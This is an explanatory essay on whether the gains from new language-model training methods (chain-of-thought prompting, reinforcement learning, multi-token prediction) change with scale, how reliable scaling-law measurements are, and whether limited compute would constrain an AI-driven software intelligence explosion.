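In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few solved examples that include the intermediate steps, so that it writes its own steps before answering. The model does not change. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared this with examples that contained only the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems.

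| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps | MAWPS, answer only | MAWPS, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | 21.6 | 30.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 43.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | 72.7 | 87.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
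| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 |

The detailed results do not support a single threshold above which writing out steps helps a model. Wei and colleagues conclude that the method helps only once models reach about 100 billion parameters, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts the crossover at about 10²³ FLOP. However, the method helped the PaLM model with eight billion parameters on four of five arithmetic tests, while it hurt the LaMDA model of the same size on all five. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, improved slightly on all five.

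Large models do not always benefit from writing out their reasoning steps. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test of algebra, doing so lowered the largest LaMDA model's score from 25.5 to 20.6 per cent. It also lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score on a commonsense test from 79.5 to 73.5 per cent. Writing out the steps helped most on problems that needed several steps and had low scores without them.

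Small models failed partly because they often repeated themselves or never reached a clear final answer. On AQuA, which has five options per question, the smallest LaMDA's score fell from 23.5 to 8.3 per cent when it was asked for steps. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, which suggests that many of the model's responses contained no usable answer.

Small models were also poor at arithmetic. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 16.6 per cent on MAWPS without written steps and 19.1 per cent with them. When the researchers used a calculator to correct the equations in those steps, the score rose to 42.7 per cent. The model could evidently set up many problems but got the arithmetic wrong. With a calculator, written steps were therefore very useful to a model well below the proposed threshold.

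### Better data lets smaller models use written steps

The difference between PaLM and LaMDA at eight billion parameters suggests that training matters as well as size. The survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) also links the threshold to the quality of the pre-training data and reports signs that training on code helps models reason step by step.

Newer models give stronger evidence. Zuhri and colleagues trained an ordinary next-token model with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens of web text and then on mathematics. With five solved examples in the prompt, it scored 39.2 per cent on GSM8K, whose own solutions include written steps. With written steps, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had scored 14.3 per cent and a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model 0.5 per cent. Training the newer model on web text took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the proposed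 threshold.

This comparison shows how much small models have improved on the task, but not exactly how much they gain from writing out steps, because it has no score for the same model answering directly. The mathematics training data may also have included problems similar to those in the test. Still, a threshold of 10²³ FLOP is hard to defend as a general rule when a model trained with far less compute can solve these problems.

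### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not require worked solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, software checks the answers, and training makes the more successful responses more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give each response a score called the advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem:

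advantage = reward − average reward

If every attempt fails, the rewards are all 0 and so are the advantages, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts, each of which succeeds with probability s, the probability of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − s)¹⁶ − s¹⁶

| Success rate per attempt | Problems that give a learning signal |
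|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

In reinforcement learning, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts gets a training signal from about 50 times as many problems as one that succeeds once in a thousand. If a larger model has the higher success rate, training it will at first use compute far more efficiently.

But the threshold also depends on the problems. A small model can begin with easier ones, while a large model needs harder ones because it learns little from problems it always solves. Khatri and colleagues improved their results by permanently removing problems once the model succeeded on at least 90 per cent of its attempts. Making more attempts per problem also helps. With 160 attempts, a model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent gets a signal on 15 per cent of problems, but uses ten times the compute per problem.

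Few experiments compare models of different sizes. Khatri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with eight billion parameters and a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. However, Scout was already stronger and had used more pre-training compute, so the result does not show that it gained more from reinforcement learning. To measure that, researchers would have to compare models with and without reinforcement learning at several sizes and estimate how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement.

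Forethought thinks this kind of reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. It cites reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones. However, Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier study, ProRL, that greatly improved a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so any minimum size can be fairly low with a suitable starting model and training method.

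### Recipes that change places during reinforcement learning

The clearest crossovers in reinforcement learning appear as one model trains for longer. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on their eight-billion-parameter model. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and fitted

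R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible improvement, and B determines how steeply the pass rate rises.

Small batches of problems gave better results early on, but larger batches overtook them and had a higher ceiling. Allowing the model to write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also slowed early progress but later led to higher scores. Some complete recipes that were ahead after a short run were also overtaken in a longer one.

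To illustrate the effect on the gain with an invented example, suppose two recipes start at a pass rate of 20 per cent and have B = 1.5. The small-batch recipe has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch recipe has a ceiling of 60 per cent and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours.

| Target pass rate | Small batches, GPU-hours | Large batches, GPU-hours | Gain from large batches |
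|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 630 | 960 | 0.66 |
| 44.5% | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1 |
| 49% | 9,400 | 3,800 | 2.5 |
| 55% | unreachable | 7,300 | undefined |

The gain passes 1 at about 2,700 GPU-hours and grows without limit as the target approaches 50 per cent. The same thing happens in pre-training when two methods have different irreducible losses.

A developer can sometimes discover such a reversal without completing the long run. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first half of several runs, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours, and predicted the second half well, but this only doubles the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares their curve, which levels off, with a simpler one in which performance keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the early results very well, and the levelling-off usually appeared only late in training. Predictions up to twice the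 compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. A ceiling estimated from a short run is therefore uncertain, and so is a reversal predicted far beyond the tested range.

The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. In the final version, the same change made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model but still helped Scout.

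### Why small models are harmed

Fixed overheads are the easiest cause to calculate. In multi-token prediction, each extra head has to give a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary does not grow with the model. By the operation counts of Zuhri and colleagues, four-token prediction adds a share of roughly

3 × V / (12 × d × L + V)

to the computation, where V is the vocabulary size, d the network's width and L its number of layers. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this is 29 per cent for a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, or about 0.3 billion parameters. For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, or about 6.5 billion parameters, it is 6 per cent. Gloeckle and colleagues measured 22 and 7 per cent at similar sizes. They blame an inefficient implementation, but the calculation suggests that small models cannot avoid much of this cost.

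The overhead does not explain the lower scores, because the compared models were trained on the same amount of text, however long training took. The loss of three layers from the shared network does not seem to be the main reason either. Aynetdinov and Akbik also tested simple heads that left the shared network at full size, and those models did about as badly as the ones that lost layers.

The more likely cause is that the tasks compete for limited capacity in the same internal representation. What the network stores to predict the fourth token leaves less room for information about the next one, and a larger network has more room for both. This explanation fits the smaller harm from predicting bytes and the benefit from token order prediction, since both make the extra task easier. If it is right, the harm should also fade gradually as models grow, and in Aynetdinov and Akbik's token models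 the increase in loss fell from 0.11 to 0.09 bits per byte between 1.3 and 3 billion parameters.

Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning are limited more by missing skills. Written steps help only if the model can carry out most of them, and reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes solves the whole problem. Developers can supply the skills through better data or a calculator, or choose easier problems, without making the model larger. Below the threshold, a bad chain of thought can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, while reinforcement learning without successes mostly wastes compute.

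### Whether pass-or-fail scores create the crossover

Many of these results come from tests that give no credit for a partly correct answer, which can make gradual progress look sudden. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability q, it solves the whole problem with probability q⁵. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 and then 59 per cent. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* reports a similar objection to claims that reasoning appears suddenly, namely that scoring only the final answer hides improvement in the intermediate steps.

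This objection is strong against claims about how abruptly an ability appears, but weaker against a crossover. If one method gives a higher q than another, it also gives a higher q⁵. A stricter score can therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between two methods on a given problem, but it can't reverse which one is better. In Aynetdinov and Akbik's experiments, multi-token prediction also increased a continuous measure of loss in small models, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause that harm.

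The scoring method can still change the model size at which a crossover appears, even when a test averages over many problems. At 1.3 billion parameters, the four-token model of Gloeckle and colleagues solved more MBPP problems than the next-token model when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had 100. Allowing more attempts gives more weight to problems that a model solves only occasionally, and the two methods had different strengths on easy and hard problems. In tests of chain-of-thought prompting, a checker that cannot find the final answer marks the response wrong even if the reasoning is correct. This could make the crossover appear at a larger model size.

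In reinforcement learning, pass-or-fail scoring is part of training as well as testing. A model that gets four steps out of five right on every attempt receives the same zero reward as one that gets none right, so it has no signal to learn from. Rewarding intermediate steps could let less capable models learn, if software can check those steps reliably.

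## How far the measurements can be trusted

Many of the values of p in the preceding sections are within 0.05 or 0.1 of 1, and a small error in the loss can create a difference of that size. For an old method with a loss of 2.9, a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093, an error of 0.03 in the loss changes the apparent gain by about 37 per cent. If the error occurs at only one end of a thousandfold range of compute, a true p of 1 would be measured as about 1.05 or 0.95.

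### Why the anchor matters in an extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. To see how much their total gain of 3,360 depends on the slopes, they made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller. The outcome depends on which point of the curve stays fixed:

| What stays fixed | Lowest total gain | Highest total gain |
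|---|---|---|
| The loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient A | 17 | 2.16 million |

Changing an exponent rotates a line on a logarithmic graph, so the result depends on the pivot. A curve that passes through a measured point, with a loss of R₀ above the floor at compute C₀, has the form

L = E + R₀ × (C / C₀)^(−a)

The usual formula with coefficient A is equivalent to setting C₀ to 1 FLOP. Changing the exponent while keeping A fixed therefore rotates the line around a point 16 orders of magnitude below the data. In the published fit, the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is 3.36 above the floor. If its exponent rises by 0.0065, a quarter of the gap, and A stays the same, the formula gives 2.65 instead, which contradicts the experiment. The range from 17 to 2.16 million therefore includes curves that are inconsistent with the data. Anchoring at 10¹⁶ FLOP removes these curves and leaves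 only the uncertainty about the slope.

Even the anchored totals differ by a factor of 74. The statistical error of the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, which would change the total by a factor of about 1.4, but the researchers expect larger errors from tuning, the data and the choice of irreducible loss. The choice of irreducible loss seems the least serious of these. When the researchers fitted it with software, it came out near 1.9 for all three designs, and varying it from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the total much less than varying the exponent did.

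Other work suggests that the statistical error of a fit is a poor guide to the error of a forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for every curve that fits a set of training runs almost as well as the best one. In an artificial example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit gave estimates that differed 75-fold for the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the compute of the largest run. In four real sets of runs, including those for Llama 3, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure did not reach the best fit.

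Their curves had five adjustable numbers, while Gundlach and colleagues fixed the irreducible loss and adjusted only two numbers. Fixing a number makes a fit look more certain without adding any data. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate much further than 300-fold.

The choice of formula is another source of error. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a new one on distant runs not used to fit either one. Their errors were similar when both were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and amounts of data, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when they were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped part of the grid.

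### Tuning errors that change with size

The new method's gain appears to grow with model size if developers tune the old method less well in large models than in small ones, and appears to shrink if they do the reverse.

The Kaplan rule shows how large such errors can be. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the rule on two collections of web text and then corrected its errors one after another. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent. The Chinchilla value is 0.5.

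| Corrections so far | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also tuning the optimizer for each size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

All three errors mainly affect small models. Leaving out the last layer understates the computation by about 10 per cent in the larger models and 90 per cent in the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is longer than the entire best run for some small models. A fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens left the smallest runs with only a few hundred updates. The Chinchilla paper attributed the discrepancy to a learning-rate decay that did not match each run's length, but correcting this lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

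Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at low compute, but by very little at high compute. Uneven tuning can therefore make a new method's gain appear to shrink as compute grows. Suppose the new method is no better than the old one, but only the new one is well tuned. If poor tuning raises the old method's loss at low compute from 2.5 to 3.0 above the floor, and the scaling exponent is 0.1, the new method appears to have a sixfold compute gain. If the effect of poor tuning disappears as compute grows 10,000-fold, the false trend has a p of about 0.8.

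The choice of what to count can distort an exponent even when the training runs are flawless. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for the best model size was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters, but 0.74 for the same models when they left out the vocabulary table.

The exponents for loss differ even more. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057, while the Chinchilla data give between 0.155 and 0.178. Dividing the Chinchilla exponent by Kaplan's would give a p of about 3, although both studies trained Transformers. Pearce and Song reproduced most of the difference by taking the Chinchilla formula, omitting the vocabulary table, using small models and leaving out the irreducible loss. Comparing exponents from separate papers is therefore unsafe unless the papers count compute and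 treat irreducible loss in the same way.

### Was the LSTM tuned well enough?

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good settings might shrink the measured gap or change its slope. They found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas many teams spent years learning how to scale Transformers.

A single setting can change the loss substantially. In one of their checks, an LSTM of width 64 reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size takes about eight times the compute. They removed dropout from all the main runs, but other inherited settings may also have been unsuitable.

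Two training choices could have hurt the larger LSTMs in particular. The researchers searched for good learning rates at widths from 32 to 256 but trained LSTMs up to a width of 384, so the largest four used rates extrapolated from smaller models. The LSTMs' training signal also went back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformers learned directly from all 128 tokens in a sequence. Larger LSTMs might have made better use of a longer signal. The sizes of these effects are unknown, but both could make the Transformer's gain seem to grow faster than it does.

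Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are the hardest to tune. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Bad tuning mainly at small sizes is the more common problem, and it would have the opposite effect. It would make the LSTMs' measured curve too steep, so the true difference from the Transformer would be larger than reported. Tuning could account for the whole difference only if the LSTMs' settings became worse as the models grew.

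Lourie and colleagues also found that 4 or 16 settings per model size were too few to reveal a scaling law. With 64 settings the law became visible, and with 256 its predictions were accurate. By that standard, the eight learning rates per size that Gundlach and colleagues tried seem too few. They started from already good recipes, but their models were of the sizes where tuning matters most.

With this more thorough method, Lourie and colleagues found that normalizing before each layer works better than normalizing after it as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues reversed this normalization change together with three other components and found a near-constant combined gain, which may therefore hide a growing gain from the normalization change.

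### Two correct rates of progress for the same models

In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts Transformers improve by about 63 per cent a year against LSTMs and by 0 per cent against dense Transformers. Both figures are correct because the gain over an LSTM is a product:

gain over LSTM = gain over dense Transformer × dense Transformer's gain over LSTM

At each point, all three gains refer to the same loss. The researchers hold the first factor at 2, so all the growth comes from the second, and thus from a change that developers made years earlier. If the gain over the LSTM starts at 100, the series looks like this:

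| Year | Gain over LSTM | Gain over dense Transformer | Gain over last year's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 163 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 | 1 |

The 63 per cent figure measures how quickly the compute saved by abandoning LSTMs has grown. Developers who want to know whether this year's methods are better than last year's need the last column instead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to calling the growth in LSTM-related savings algorithmic progress, since nobody has improved an algorithm.

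For a third baseline, Transformers trained by the Kaplan rule, the formula for the gain implies yet another growth rate, about 55 per cent a year at 2023 levels of compute. An estimate of progress should therefore come with both its baseline and its level of compute.

### When better developers also use more data

Estimates from historical models have a different weakness, because developers choose how much compute and data to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this choice could bias the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who assume that every developer's methods are equally good at a given date.

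His argument is easiest to follow if the irreducible loss and the limit from model size are ignored. Let D be the amount of training text, t the date, r the true rate at which methods improve, and q how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that date. Then

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β × r × t − β × q

The analyst can't observe q. If developers with better methods also use more text, both factors lower their models' loss, but a statistical fit attributes the whole difference to the text, so the estimated exponent b is larger than the true β. If developers with better methods use less text, b is too small.

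An error in b also changes the estimated rate of progress. Suppose training text grows at a rate d. Loss then falls each year by β × (d + r) on the logarithmic scale, and the fitted model has to reproduce that fall:

b × (d + estimated r) = β × (d + r)

estimated r = (β / b) × (d + r) − d

With d = 1 and a true r of 0.45, the estimated r is 0.21 if the exponent is 20 per cent too high and 0.81 if it is 20 per cent too low.

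Whitfill simulated the effect with the dates and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues used. True progress of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and as 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. Both estimates depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Whitfill also notes that controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04, and suggests as a first pass that Ho and colleagues overstate progress ninefold. One of the researchers behind the original estimate, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill's algebra makes it unlikely that selection explains the whole difference. Ho and colleagues estimate that effective data doubled every nine months, which gives an r of about 0.92. If b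 is 0.04 and β is 0.37, the equation above gives a negative true r whenever text grew by more than about 11 per cent a year. Training sets grew much faster than that, so other differences between the studies must account for much of the gap. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how q and D are related.

The same problem can produce a false slope. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best engineers, a line fitted to one year's models will be steeper than the line for any single method. If this correlation becomes stronger over time, the newer methods will look super-linear. Whitfill recommends using experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or historical cases in which something changed a developer's compute without affecting its methods.

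### Only the successful methods remain

Researchers mostly study methods that developers still use. Suppose three methods each have a gain of 1.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with p equal to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 10²⁴ FLOP, their gains are about 0.4, 1.5 and 6. Developers of large models would abandon the first method, and a later study of the other two would find an average p of 1.05, although the average for all three was 1. This selection effect applies to both Foley and colleagues' seven methods and the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, since nearly all of them are well known because they worked.

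Selecting methods through small experiments has the opposite effect, because it can make gains appear to shrink with scale. If a team tests 20 useless methods, each with a true gain of 1 (no improvement), and each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, the best will typically appear to have a gain of about 1.2. A larger follow-up will probably show a gain near 1, and the team may conclude that the benefit disappeared with scale. Repeating the test at the original size would show that the method never helped. Small tests also lead teams to discard methods that have a gain below 1 at that size but would help at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods could be hard to discover.

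### What counts as better

The same change can produce different gains in loss, benchmark scores and running time. According to Lourie and colleagues, earlier work found that as few as 39 per cent of benchmark tasks improve reliably with scale. They rely instead on evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their loss is equal, even with different architectures. This makes loss a good measure for comparing architectures but not training texts. Benchmarks can be used to compare models trained on different texts, but Epoch AI notes that developers may tune their models to the tests, making progress look faster than it is.

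*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how far the measures can differ. A recent small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The author roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. With those factors, comparing the FLOP needed to reach the same test score would show a gain of about 40-fold, while comparing the learning methods on the same text would show a gain of about 5-fold.

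Running time can also change the slope. The gain in chip-hours is

gain in time = gain in FLOP × (new method's utilization / old method's utilization)

where utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a run achieves. If a method has a constant twofold gain in FLOP, but its utilization falls from 40 to 30 per cent in large runs while the old method's stays at 40, its gain in time falls from 2 to 1.5. The method is near-linear in FLOP and sub-linear in chip-hours.

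### A decisive test

The noisier the measurements, the wider the range of compute an experiment needs. If p is 1.05, the gain grows by 12 per cent for each factor of ten in compute. If each measured gain has a random error of 10 per cent, the difference between two of them has an error of about 14 per cent. Over two factors of ten in compute, the gain rises by 26 per cent, which on a logarithmic scale is only about 1.6 times that error. Over three, it rises by 41 per cent, or about 2.4 times the error, which is enough to detect.

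A suitable experiment would follow the plan proposed earlier for mixture-of-experts models. Both methods would train on the same text. The new method's runs would use 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, and the old method's runs would use enough compute to reach the same losses as the new method. One team would do all the runs, count all the computation, including the vocabulary layers, and record running time.

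The small models would need the most careful tuning. At a loss of 2.9, an error of 10 per cent in compute corresponds to only about 0.009 in loss. Settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best are far too imprecise, since at four characters per token their loss can be almost 0.3 higher. The team would therefore try a few hundred settings for each method at the smallest size and fewer at larger sizes, with the same effort for both methods. It would also run a new search at 10²¹ FLOP to check the chosen settings, because a formula fitted to small models may fail there. Tuning small models takes little compute. The search by Porian and colleagues used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly six days on one H100 chip at 40 per cent utilization.

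Each final run would need at least three repeats with different random starting values. Averaging three repeats reduces a random error of 10 per cent to about 6 per cent, but it doesn't remove the error from a badly chosen learning rate, which affects every repeat in the same way.

The last step is to predict the loss of a larger run before training it. Porian and colleagues did this with a model trained on about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend, but the run was only about three times as large as those used to make the prediction. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives a better example from particle physics. It fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted the losses of five later models, the largest with 113 times as much compute, to within 1 per cent. Even an error of 1 per cent may be too large for comparing methods, because at a language-model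 loss of 3.0 it corresponds to about a third more or less compute.

In the proposed experiment, the held-out run of the new method would use 10²² FLOP. From the middle of the measured range to that point, a gain with a p of 1.05 rises by about a third, while a constant gain stays the same. The team would publish both predictions in advance, with a margin of error. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that the usual method, refitting the curve to resampled data, makes such margins too narrow. A better method is to set aside the largest existing runs, predict them from the smaller ones and use the errors to estimate the margin.

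If the gain is about 3, the old method needs about 3 × 10²² FLOP to match the held-out run, and the two runs together would take about 12 days on a hundred H100s. A result near one of the two predictions would favour the value of p used to make it. If the result fits neither, the slope has probably changed with scale, and a single p estimated from the smaller runs would be a poor basis for predicting runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

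## What follows if compute stops growing

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. It could happen only if algorithms can keep improving quickly while compute stays fixed. This also matters to governments, because limits on hardware restrain AI less if better algorithms can replace the missing compute.

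Models of such an explosion usually centre on a number r, the returns to research. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. Efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to

(research effort so far)^(r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

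*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute for experiments from compute for training the final model, and a shortage of either could hold back progress. If only large experiments reveal good methods, researchers with fixed compute will find fewer of them. If a method's gain grows with scale, developers who can't enlarge their training runs will benefit less from the methods they already have.

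### Josephson and Davidson on small experiments

Josephson focuses mainly on experiments. He argues that a software intelligence explosion is less likely if the largest advances need a lot of compute to find and confirm. Davidson objects that researchers might extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, an argument he gives in full in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments near the largest scale has fallen over the past ten years. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

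Josephson concedes much of Davidson's point by replying that mid-sized experiments are probably informative enough, though few organisations can afford them. If all compute stopped growing, the largest training runs would stop growing too, and a leading company could keep running as many mid-sized experiments as it does now.

The steady pace of progress that Davidson cites is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger training runs can produce apparent progress without any discoveries. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the gain over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run. Discovery could therefore have slowed while measured progress stayed fast.

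Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same capability takes half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level. But a method whose gain grows with scale helps small experiments least. If its gain is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 32 at 10²⁴ FLOP, it makes the largest runs far more efficient but lets researchers run only twice as many small experiments.

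### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute of all the experiments in the original paper where the paper gave enough detail. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. ZeRO, which divides a model's training across many chips, took almost no total compute but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, in many cases because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed only short tests.

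Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed perform about 10²³ operations in a year, roughly 2,500 times the compute used in the Transformer paper.

These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale, so they are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The compute they needed might still be lower than these figures, since researchers with less compute might have been more economical.

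The compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that used negligible compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for the training runs of notable models. If both trends are right, the compute used in research experiments grew roughly as the two-thirds power of the compute used in training runs, and the ratio of the first to the second fell about elevenfold over five years.

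*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do. Barnett's trend suggests that the initial experiments have needed a less than proportional increase, though compute for the later tests that he could not count may have grown faster.

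### Predicting large runs from small ones

A gain that changes with scale can still be predictable. Suppose a method has gains of 0.50, 0.79 and 1.26 at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. A researcher who ran all three tests would see the gain rising. If the trend held, the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 8. If the estimate of the exponent p were wrong by 0.05, the gain would still be between 5 and 13, so the method would be worth adopting.

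Some evidence suggests that such extrapolation works. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one recipe will perform is easier than predicting which of two methods will perform better. The paper also warns that small runs alone can't show whether a prediction will hold at larger scale, so researchers with fixed compute would still have to use some of it on larger runs to check their predictions.

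Better experimental practice could reduce the need for scale. Developers often compare training texts by training small models on each with identical settings, although the best settings may differ between texts. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested 23 ways of preparing training data and found that lowering the small models' learning rates was enough to make their results correlate strongly with those of fully tuned large models. Lourie and colleagues likewise think small experiments can guide large runs if researchers first explore a small model's settings thoroughly and then use simple rules to scale them up. Automated researchers would be well suited to this work, which takes many small runs and a lot of patience.

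Evidence from inside companies is less encouraging. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho also thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model like GPT-2. Someone could have had the idea at that scale, but testing whether it worked required a more capable model.

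### Can more researchers make up for fixed compute?

Economists use a standard formula to describe how well one input can replace another. For AI research, with equal weights on compute K and research labour L, it is

pace of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K, L and the pace all equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can achieve. With K fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and the pace reaches a ceiling of

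0.5^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.4, roughly the value for labour and capital in US manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace. For ρ = −0.2, it is 32 times. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates but thinks the most likely range for AI research is −0.2 to 0. The economic estimates describe small changes in the number of workers, while automated researchers could also be smarter and faster, and could reorganise research to use less compute.

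Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well the two inputs replace each other. They fitted two versions of the formula. In the baseline version, research depends on the amount of compute. In the other, it depends on how many near-frontier experiments that compute can run, so research needs more compute as training runs grow.

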